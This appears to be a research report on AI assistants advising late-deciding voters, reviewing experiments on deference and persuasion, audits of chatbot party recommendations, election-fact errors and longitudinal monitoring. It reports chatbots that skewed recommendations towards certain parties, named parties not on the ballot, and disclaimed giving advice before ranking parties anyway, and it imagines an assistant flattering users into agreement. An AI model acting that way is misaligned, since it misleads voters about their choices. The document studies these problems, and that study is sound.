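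The design also makes it hard to tell how much the AI influenced the experts. An expert who ignored the AI would still tend to raise her estimate on a second look if her first one had been too low. A reasonably accurate AI judging the same image would also have given a higher figure, so she would seem to be following its advice. Hurried first estimates contain more error, so this effect could be stronger under the countdown. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to the advice.

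The researchers also counted cases in which an expert switched from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. These made up about 7% of the AI-assisted judgments, 19 of 280 with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, so hurried experts didn't abandon correct judgments more often. Their average error in these cases was larger (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with only 19 cases in each condition, a rough calculation suggests the difference could be due to chance.

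Results from earlier experiments conflict on whether haste makes people defer to AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. This fits the need for closure, which should make rushed people hold on to a decision they have already made. In another experiment, people under time pressure saved time, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making any decision.

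These tasks involve a number or a choice from a list, whereas a voter may have to weigh conflicting documents. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a task closer to the voter's in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water was offering money if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept and explain why in an essay, using seven documents that included a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

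The researchers randomly varied whether participants had 10 or 30 minutes and when they could use a chatbot with access to all the documents. Essays gained points for making valid arguments, citing documents and assessing how trustworthy those documents were. They lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
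|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they began on their own. Chance is very unlikely to explain this reversal, but most of the individual comparisons are uncertain. In the ten-minute groups, having the chatbot from the start was clearly better than getting it at the end, but not clearly better than never having it. In the 30-minute groups, no two groups' average essay scores differed significantly.

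Extra time helped people who started without the chatbot much more than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes instead of ten, people who started without it scored three to four points higher on their essays and made about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them. Those who had it from the start scored about one point higher and made almost no more of these arguments. With 30 minutes, people who never had the chatbot remembered the main points of about three of the seven documents, while people who had it throughout remembered about two. With ten minutes, everyone remembered about two.

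Late advice helped when people had enough time. In the 30-minute groups, people who got the chatbot late wrote as many arguments as people who never had it, but balanced the two sides better. Some had argued only against the company's offer, then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons and added points in the offer's favor. In the ten-minute groups, many who got the chatbot late said they could not make good use of it.

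Whether last-minute advice bypasses deliberation depends on what the late decider would have done without the assistant. If she has ten minutes left, she would probably have read and remembered little, so an assistant that gives her several relevant reasons may well improve her thinking. If she has a free evening and asks the assistant immediately, she may miss arguments that she would have found by herself. She may not notice this, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the chatbot conditions.

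None of these experiments involved a real election, and no study found so far has randomly varied how long before a real vote people receive AI advice. Researchers couldn't ethically give deliberately wrong advice in such a study, but they could give some voters a recommendation with its reasons and others the recommendation alone. If the reasons affected choices two weeks before the vote but not on the last evening, the deadline would probably be making people follow the advice instead of using their own judgment.

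### Whether people can reject bad advice

The best evidence on whether people can reject AI advice comes from experiments where the right answer is known. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered 736 questions in total, first unaided and then with an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right, so they were far from accepting everything.

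People who can't fully screen advice depend on its quality. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. By a rough calculation, about 110 answers went from wrong to right and more than 20 from right to wrong. But the pathologists' AI moved them to the correct side of the threshold in 29 cases and to the wrong side in 38, partly because it was unreliable on about half of the images.

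Giving reasons with the advice doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's prediction more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, and they were best at telling the two apart when they saw only the prediction. Explanations made them follow the AI more, but much of the increase came from wrong predictions, so their accuracy didn't improve. They took longest when the explanation was extremely persuasive. A voter can therefore spend time reading an assistant's many reasons without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

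More time has mixed effects too. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They seem to have become more skeptical in general rather than better at telling the two apart. The study didn't assign decision times, so difficult questions may have caused both the longer times and the rejections.

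Prompting people to think at a particular point is more promising. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

### Whether AI persuasion is shallow

Political claims are usually harder to check than a diagnosis. In the British policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could barely tell whether the persuader's claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 (0 is no relationship, 1 a perfect one) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely related as accurate ones to their feeling that they had learned a lot.

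The AI's long, almost instant replies may have left people little time to think of objections. Limiting the speed and length of its replies made it less persuasive. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned also fell, each by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much. People seem to have responded mainly to the information, or at least to the impression of being informed.

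Each additional claim might persuade people a little because they weigh it. A larger number of claims might also be more likely to include one that addresses what a particular person cares about. Both explanations are compatible with deliberation. But people might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the less involved students did in 1984. Hackenburg and colleagues can't separate these explanations with their data. An experiment could do so by varying the number and quality of an AI's claims independently.

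People who fail to spot a false claim may still have thought about it carefully. A voter can carefully weigh a false claim about a judge's record and still be misled, because nothing in the claim itself shows that it is false and she would have to look it up to find out. Near a deadline, the lack of time to check facts may therefore do more harm than the lack of time to reflect on them.

The rate at which the effects faded is some evidence that the persuasion wasn't unusually shallow. According to the two-route theory, opinions formed without much thought should fade sooner. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, who wrote shorter messages more slowly. But after five to ten months, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'.

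Those percentages are imprecise. The confidence interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from below zero to 1.9 points, which is about a quarter of the original effect. The interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from about 3% to 26% of the original. The results give no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, but they don't rule it out. Both kinds of persuasion may have been fairly shallow, since most of each effect disappeared. These participants had no deadline, so a voter in a hurry might think less than they did.

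### Comparing AI conversations with citizen deliberation

Another way to judge an assistant's influence is to compare it with that of a process most people would consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this comparison. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Then they ask for the citizens' opinions again. The changes suggest what the public would think if it had more time and information.

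The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest to chat about travel. They told participants to treat the AI as a discussion partner and did not instruct the AI to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

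For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with that in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support through conversations with an AI. This relationship was statistically significant for the proposals about chatbots and for the others, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

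However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the AI conversations, while it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that people heard more of what they wanted to hear from the models than they would have from fellow citizens with opposing views, although they did not test this. The physicians' AI similarly repeated their own diagnoses back to them.

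The benchmark measures changes in opinion without measuring their causes. Suppose one assistant explains the arguments for a carbon tax, and another flatters its users until they agree to support one. If deliberating citizens had also moved towards the tax, both assistants would score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can have different causes and advise against training models to match the benchmark.

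It also assumes that deliberative polls are a good standard. The experts who choose what goes into the briefing materials can't be completely neutral. The data are all American, and opinions may already have changed on fast-moving topics such as chatbots, which account for about half of the proposals. An assistant with newer or better information could be right to move people the other way.

The result is mildly reassuring about late deciders' use of assistants that no one has set up to persuade, because it makes a large systematic distortion on these policy questions less likely. But the averages could hide people who accepted the AI's view without thinking, and the study involved neither candidates nor a deadline.

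### When a shortcut serves the voter

An assistant that does much of a voter's thinking may still help her vote for what she wants. Political scientists have long argued that people can choose well with little knowledge if they use good shortcuts, such as a party label or the advice of a well-informed friend. Researchers measure how well people choose by how often they vote correctly, which means casting the vote they would have cast with full information.

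McGregor (2012), in *When voters decide*, applied this idea to the 2004 Canadian federal election. He placed voters on six issues, such as the environment and military spending, according to their survey answers, and added Quebec independence as a seventh issue in that province. He placed the parties on the same issues according to their manifestos, giving more weight to issues a party had written more about. He counted a vote as correct if it went to the party closest to the voter overall. By this measure, 47.5% voted correctly.

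Late deciders did worse:

| When the voter decided | Share voting correctly |
|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 54.9% |
| Before the debates | 44.5% |
| During or just after the debates | 44.4% |
| In the last two weeks | 40.1% |
| On election day | 35.3% |

Election-day deciders voted correctly only slightly more often than if they had picked a major party at random. A random pick would have been correct a quarter of the time in Quebec, which had four major parties, and a third of the time elsewhere, where there were three. Following the campaign closely helped. Among people who decided from the debates onward, 45.2% of the more attentive voted correctly, compared with 34.8% of the less attentive. But even among attentive people, those who decided on election day did almost 15 percentage points worse than those who had decided before the campaign.

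Suppose 1,000 election-day deciders follow an assistant's recommendation without thinking about it. On their own, about 353 would vote correctly. If the assistant names the right party 60% of the time, about 600 would. Following it would help these voters on average whenever it is right more than about 35% of the time, even though they would not have deliberated by any standard. They would do better still if they could spot some of its mistakes.

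This is the strongest argument for giving a direct answer to someone who has run out of time. However, the assistant's 400 mistakes could distort the result more than the 647 these voters would make by themselves, because the assistant's might all favor the same party, while the voters' are likely to be spread across several.

McGregor's measure also leaves out much of what people vote on, such as the leaders' competence and honesty. It implies that the left-wing New Democratic Party should have received about 41% of the vote in his sample, when it actually received 17%. Earlier researchers, whose methods often count party loyalty as well as policy, put the share of correct votes in the same election above 70%.

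Tactical voting may explain part of the gap between early and late deciders. A New Democrat who votes Liberal to keep the Conservatives out counts as voting incorrectly, even though she chose deliberately. McGregor estimates that in the 2006 and 2008 elections, 18% of tactical voters decided on election day, compared with fewer than 9% of people who voted for their favorite party. If an assistant matched a tactical voter to the party closest to her views and she followed its advice, her vote would count as correct but could help elect the candidate she most wanted to stop.

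## What assistants tell voters who ask whom to choose

Whether a late decider benefits from following an assistant's advice depends on how often the advice is right, which researchers usually judge by comparing it with the results of voting advice applications.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

Users of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch applications, answer about 30 questions, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements. The application then works out how close the user is to each party. The exact rule differs between tools, but *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* uses one that resembles Wahl-O-Mat's:

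congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on that issue, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. The vertical bars give the size of the difference between the two positions, and Σ adds up the results for all the issues. A voter who agrees with a party on everything has a congruence of zero. Disagreement, especially on issues that matter to her, makes the figure more negative.

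Here is an invented voter with three parties to choose from. Positions on each issue run from 1 to 11, and higher numbers mean more public services with higher taxes, tighter limits on immigration, and economic growth ahead of climate policy. Importance runs from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
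| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Climate | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| **Congruence** | | | **−28** | **−16** | **−24** |

Party B is the best match. Party A would win narrowly if all three issues counted equally, with a total distance of 7 against 8 for Party B, but it is far from the voter on the issue that matters most to her. Anyone with the formula can check this result and see what would change it. Party B stays ahead of Party A unless the voter lowers the importance of immigration to 2, which produces a tie.

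A public method isn't necessarily neutral. The designers decide which issues to include, and a different matching rule can match the same person with a different party. Users also have to understand the statements. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who doesn't understand ten of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements ends up clicking at random, whereas a chatbot could explain the terms.

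An assistant has no published formula for recommending a party. It generates its answer from patterns in its training text and from any web pages it retrieves. Chance plays a part, so asking the same question again can produce a different recommendation. The assistant can list reasons for its choice, but it generates those in the same way, so they may not be what led to the recommendation.

### Parties that absorb their neighbors

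The Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat shortly before the October 2025 election. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

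The authority used the same number of profiles for every party, so forecasts that those two parties would win the most seats don't justify the result. With 15 parties, good matching would have put one of the two first about 13% of the time, or somewhat more if their positions overlapped with those of neighboring parties.

DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that chatbots ranked PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%. The chatbots matched each of these parties with voters from its own side of the political spectrum. The farmers' party BBB and the Christian Democrats hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly. D66 also rarely came first in the chatbots' advice, although it finished first in the election with disproportionate support from late deciders. A late decider whose views were closest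 to D66's would probably have received the wrong advice.

Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the authority, suggested that a language model picks a party that looks like a safe choice for that end of the spectrum and can fail to distinguish between similar parties. Large parties also appear more often in training text. But JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, came up surprisingly often, so prominence can't be the whole explanation.

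The favored party also depends on the question. Testers for IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* described no views and asked which single party would be good for the Netherlands. ChatGPT named D66 three-quarters of the time, Grok usually chose the center-right VVD, and Copilot declined to choose. Gemini changed its advice, partly because of earlier messages in the chat. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that when researchers in Denmark gave chatbots fictitious voters, some parties again came up far more often than others.

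Local elections are harder still, because less has been written about the parties. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority did a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026 and found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Dutch local media also reported that AI-based voting tools were recommending parties that weren't standing. The interior minister wrote in reply to parliamentary questions that the answers of such tools remained unreliable even under very strict instructions (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). By then the founder of one of them, keus.nl, which ran on Claude, had taken it offline.

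Limiting a tool's sources can at least reduce the problem. The developers of Wahl.Chat, a chatbot for Germany's 2025 election, had it rely on party manifestos and tell users when a manifesto didn't address their question. One developer still warned that a determined user could push it towards a biased answer.

### The same question asked ten times

The Dutch results show which parties chatbots favor on average, but not whether one voter would get the same answer twice. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group, tested this before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election and described the design in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). Researchers prepared five sets of political views, each copied from one party's positions in the Hungarian voting advice application Voksmonitor. They gave each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, asking each chatbot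 ten times for voting advice and ten times for the percentage match with each party. They collected all 200 answers in late March, less than three weeks before the vote.

The preliminary results cover the two leading parties, the governing Fidesz and the opposition Tisza:

| Views copied from | ChatGPT identified the party as the best fit | Gemini identified the party as the best fit |
|---|---|---|
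| Fidesz | 5 of 10 answers | 10 of 10 answers |
| Tisza | 0 of 10 answers | 1 of 10 answers |

With only ten attempts per cell, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. But chance can't plausibly explain why Gemini recognized the Fidesz views every time and the Tisza views only once.

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. Polls consistently showed that DK had no significant chance of reaching the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament, so a voter who followed this advice would probably not have helped anyone win a seat. Tisza won the election with a two-thirds majority.

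The percentage matches were unstable as well as opaque. Given the same Fidesz views, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another, although the Socialists weren't on the national ballot. Every Gemini answer included a percentage for Momentum, which wasn't running either. GMX reported that 96% of responses in the full study mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

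Tisza had risen quickly since 2024, and models that rely on older text may have had little information about it. This fits the Dutch pattern if the advice depends on how much people had written about a party by the time of training, rather than on its current popularity. In both countries, the assistants disadvantaged voters whose party had recently gained support. Many late deciders may be among them, since a party that surges during a campaign wins some of its voters late.

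Both systems often began by saying they couldn't tell the user how to vote or calculate an exact match, then ranked parties anyway. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Liberties' own summary, raises the concern that such a disclaimer makes the rest of the answer look more careful than it is. The study didn't test how voters reacted, so this remains a plausible guess.

### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

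Audits that copy a party's positions test an easy case, because real voters agree with one party on taxes and another on immigration. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, by William John Atkinson and Paul Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, used the views of real voters surveyed after Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on the three scales in the example above, rated the importance of each issue and reported how they had voted.

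The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these positions and ratings, in files of 20 people, and asked which party each person should vote for. They left out age, education and other personal characteristics. The paper states that Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but it also lists the party each person had voted for among the columns in the files. If Gemini could see those votes, they may have influenced its advice. The researchers then calculated each person's congruence with seven parties, using the formula above and party positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey of political experts. What they call the expert model, a stand-in for a conventional voting advice application, recommended the party with the highest congruence.

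Gemini chose the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of voters. If voters had followed its advice, just over half would have chosen a party closer to their own positions than the one they actually voted for, and just over 12% would have chosen one further away (the paper's introduction says just over 10%). A little over a third had already voted for the party Gemini recommended. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to being about a point and a half closer to the party on one issue of the highest importance.

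Voters with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and voters with the least education gained 32% more than those with the most. Gemini's choice fell short of the best available party by about the same amount at every level of interest and education. The less interested gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated positions. This matters because voting advice applications mainly attract young, educated and politically interested people, who need them least, while many people without much interest in politics already have an assistant on their phones.

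The study didn't record when people decided. In McGregor's Canadian data, late deciders were less likely to vote for the party closest to them, so they might also gain more than average. But some of those gains would be illusory, because a tactical vote also counts as a mismatch.

Gemini's errors favored some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, about 1.5 times as often as the expert model, which chose the AfD for 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). Just under 15% of the sample reported having voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2% of voters, compared with 5% for the expert model, and mostly recommended the Social Democrats instead. It also hardly ever chose the BSW, a small party that doesn't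 fit neatly on the left or right.

As in the Netherlands, the assistant usually named a party on the correct side of the political spectrum, but the wrong one. Simple left-wing bias doesn't explain this. The Danish researchers did find that every chatbot they tested gave answers that placed it in the center or to the left of it, and they cited similar findings from Germany, but a model's own answers to political questions are evidently a poor guide to which party it will recommend to someone else.

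The researchers offer several possible causes. The AfD has received heavy media attention, so it may be more prominent in the training data. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to recommend the AfD to voters who want tighter limits. Or Gemini may not be matching voters to the party with the closest positions at all. Any reluctance among respondents to admit voting for the AfD can't explain the gap, because both sets of recommendations are based on the same answers.

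The comparison also favors the expert model over Gemini. The expert model picks the party with the highest congruence according to the same expert ratings used to score the result, so Gemini can never score higher. If a party changed its position after the 2024 ratings and Gemini's recommendation reflected the change, a better recommendation would count as a mistake. Part of the 30% disagreement could therefore come from errors in the expert ratings, though there is no way to tell how much.

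### What three issues leave out

Three issues are enough to compare Gemini with the expert model, because both started from the same answers about them, but too few to show that half of German voters chose badly. For example, a tenant who voted for a party because it promised to limit rents would appear to gain from switching to one closer to her on climate policy, even if that party opposed the limit.

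Adding one issue can reverse a match. Suppose the voter in the example gives housing an importance of 5 and is one point from Party A on it but five from Party B. Party A's congruence falls from −28 to −33 and Party B's from −16 to −41, so A becomes the better match. Like McGregor's measure, the formula also leaves out everything except policy.

Real conversations could produce better or worse recommendations than this test did. A voter can raise any issue with an assistant, including one that no application's designers thought of. But she will probably describe her views in a sentence or two instead of rating them from 1 to 11, and earlier chats may affect the answer. The study also used a single model and doesn't report repeating the test for any person, so it can't show how many of the 6,022 recommendations would have changed on a second attempt.

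### Dates, procedures and lists of candidates

Assistants have improved on questions about how to vote, which have definite answers. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a 2024 test of several models, most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 gave the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots regularly made up voting details, including election dates.

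*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American nonprofit States United, found far fewer errors. In September and October 2025, States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries basic questions about registration and election dates, and collected 497 answers for six states. It found a factual error in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it asked a wider range of questions about three states and found no errors in 402 answers.

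Some of Google's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because in early February it began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can't give a wrong date. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so its improvement is more convincing.

But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Arizona was the worst case, with at least nine candidates for governor and more still filing. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for questions about candidates. In nearly all the conditions tested, neither company's answers linked to the state's official election site.

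States United calls this a structural weakness, because the list of candidates changes faster than AI systems update their information. But the researchers asked while candidates could still enter these races. The list is final by the time voters have their ballots, and a voter who uploads a photo of her ballot gives the assistant all the names. Even then, the assistant may have plenty of material on two of the nine candidates and almost none on the rest.

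Finding no errors in one test doesn't rule out errors elsewhere. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test of 75 questions about the Scottish election of May 2026, in which an average of 44.4% of answers were at least partly wrong. Grok did best, with errors in about 9%. Days before the Welsh election, held on the same date, BBC Wales reporters posed as fictional voters and asked leading chatbots whom to vote for, who was standing in their area and how the voting system worked. According to CARE (2026), a British charity, the BBC found that several of the chatbots gave inaccurate and confusing answers, and that some of them at first refused to say whom to vote for.

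These tests may have used harder questions or a stricter standard than the American test did. Scotland and Wales also have smaller electorates and probably less online material for a model to draw on. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong even in the United States.

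### Errors that nobody can correct in time

A wrong answer about a voting deadline does more damage the evening before than three weeks ahead, because voters have less time to learn the right date. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant when their mail ballots must arrive, and 7% get the wrong date. If they ask three weeks ahead, perhaps 80% of those 70 people will learn the right date in time, from a letter or a neighbor, and 14 will miss the deadline. If they ask the evening before, perhaps only 10% will, and 63 will miss it. At these correction rates, which are invented for illustration, the error rate would have to fall from 7% to about 1.6% to limit the late loss to 14 votes.

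It also takes a large test to show that errors are rare enough. An assistant could answer 300 questions in a row correctly and still have a true error rate of 1%, and at that rate nine of the 1,000 late voters would lose their ballots.

A wrong date or polling place is the most serious of these errors for the individual voter, because it may keep her from voting at all. It is also the easiest to prevent, since the right answer is on an official website. ChatGPT mentioned that website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. Google never recommended it in words in its lists of links, although those shown to signed-out users contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites.

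If an assistant recommends a party that isn't standing, the voter will discover the error, but perhaps only in the voting booth, when she can no longer ask again. If she is filling in a mail ballot at home, she still can. A recommendation for the wrong party among those on the ballot is harder to notice at any time. The Hungarian voter whom ChatGPT steered towards DK would have found DK on her ballot and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

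The quickest check for a voter in a hurry is to ask the assistant again. If it names the best match 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three answers will be right about 78% of the time, and three different answers would be a reason not to rely on any of them. But asking again only helps with random errors. ChatGPT never recommended Tisza in ten attempts, so a voter who asked three times would have become more confident in bad advice. Asking another company's assistant may not help either, because assistants can lean the same way, and a shared lean can add up across many voters.

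A single name also hides how close the alternatives were. A user who sees congruence scores of −16 and −17 in an application can tell that two parties suit her almost equally well and that one more issue could decide between them. If an assistant names only the first, the near tie looks like a clear answer, and a voter with no time to read about both parties will probably accept it.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. That result concerns knowledge of issues, not recommendations about whom to choose. There is good evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes about registration and election dates, at least in the United States, but no comparable evidence yet that they have become better at keeping up with new parties, giving the same recommendation twice or choosing between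 parties with similar positions.

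## When to test an assistant's influence and accuracy

Even thorough testing before release may not show how an assistant will answer a voter on the evening before an election. By then the company may have replaced the model, a candidate may have withdrawn, and the assistant will be using newer web pages.

### What changes between a test and a vote

Anthropic published election test results for its models Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, about six months before the American midterms. By September its customers were using Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before the vote.

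A service can also change while its name stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used ordinary consumer apps to ask five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to rate 40 decisions by recent American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. The test was repeated twice a day for 30 days from September 13, 2026. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its ratings shifted on exactly those days. Mistral's ratings shifted in the middle of the month and stayed that way. Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out. The apps gave users little or no sign of these changes. A test of Sonnet 5 on one random day would have had a one-in-five chance of falling on an unusual day.

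Most of the ratings were stable, though. Two configurations rating the same presidential decision on the same day disagreed about whether it was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. For most configurations, waiting a month changed the ratings less than switching chatbots did. But these decisions were months or years old, so a few weeks of news added little information about them. A live campaign produces much more new material.

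Assistants find much of that material through web search. In an experiment described by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, five models from three companies overwhelmingly steered left-leaning voter profiles to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers, Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki, trace this to the information that AI systems can access. If they are right, advice could change in the last week because a newspaper opened or closed its site to AI systems, even if no model changed. Search can also turn up false reports. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) assembled ten articles for each of five questions about the midterms, and one article in the set for a Senate candidate misattributed views about 9/11 to Abdul El-Sayed.

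The mix of users changes too. States United cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. New users may phrase their questions differently from the early users whose habits shaped the tests.

Separate audits can't measure these changes, because they differ in too many other ways. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the evaluator Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. A few months earlier, States United had found none in 402 answers. Assistants probably hadn't become that much worse in between; the two groups asked different questions. To detect a change, researchers have to keep asking the same questions. They also have to start early, because nobody can go back to see what an assistant would have answered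 last month (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### The same questions every day

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024, a week after the vote. Eight models answered from their training alone: four from OpenAI, including GPT-4o, three from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 series, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. A ninth, from Perplexity, searched the web. The researchers made the other three by giving a search tool to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the findings about them are of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

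The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or asking for a short answer. That made 12,606 queries, and Fortune (2025) reports that the study collected more than 16 million answers. The work cost about $33,500 plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google, or roughly 0.3 cents per answer.

They separated 158 questions whose answers the campaign should not affect, such as when the election is or how a candidate voted before 2024, from 415 whose answers it might affect, such as which recent stories could hurt a candidate. When answers to the first group change, the likely cause is the model or its safeguards. The eight models without web access provide a further check because they can't retrieve the day's news.

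To compare so many free-text answers, the researchers converted each into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average of that model's answers to the same question over the whole period. A lasting change in a model's answers appears as a step in the graph.

The researchers found sudden changes in the models' answers on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the last had a known cause, a new version of GPT-4o. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models changed at once while Gemini did not, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The changes were mostly mild. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares by gender, partly on the grounds that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterwards it typically answered that Harris and Trump had not been confirmed as nominees, which was wrong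 by then. In late September the same model went from refusing to break down the vote by income to adding that poorer voters may lean Democratic.

The researchers also had to change their questions when Joe Biden left the race on July 21. Two days later, they added questions about Harris and kept those about Biden. After the Democrats nominated Harris, the models picked Biden less often when asked which candidate best fitted a trait such as "honest" or "decisive". The researchers caution that they can't attribute the drop to the nomination.

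If an answer changes once, exactly halfway through the study, the graph of distances shows no step, because the average falls midway between the old and new versions and both are equally far from it. Comparing each day with the day before would avoid this. A large distance also doesn't show whether an answer got better, and swapping one candidate's name for another may barely change the distance. One apparent step in the graph, for the version of GPT-4o with web search, probably came from the study's length limit, which cut off more of the answers from mid-October.

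Cen and colleagues used the companies' programming interfaces because consumer apps limited the number of questions and tailored answers to past chats. Vasilyev's later study used the apps, but with only 55 items. Neither study measured effects on voters.

A fixed list also can't contain questions about events that nobody foresaw. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) shows one way to cover them. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports and put them to six chatbots, typically within 24 hours of publication. An election monitor needs new questions like these to test whether an assistant has kept up with events, as well as a fixed list to show whether the assistant has changed.

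### What Anthropic tested for 2026

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they can try a model before its release and switch its safeguards off. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of prompts from across the political spectrum | 95% | 96% |
| Appropriate responses to 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests | 100% | 99.8% |
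| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
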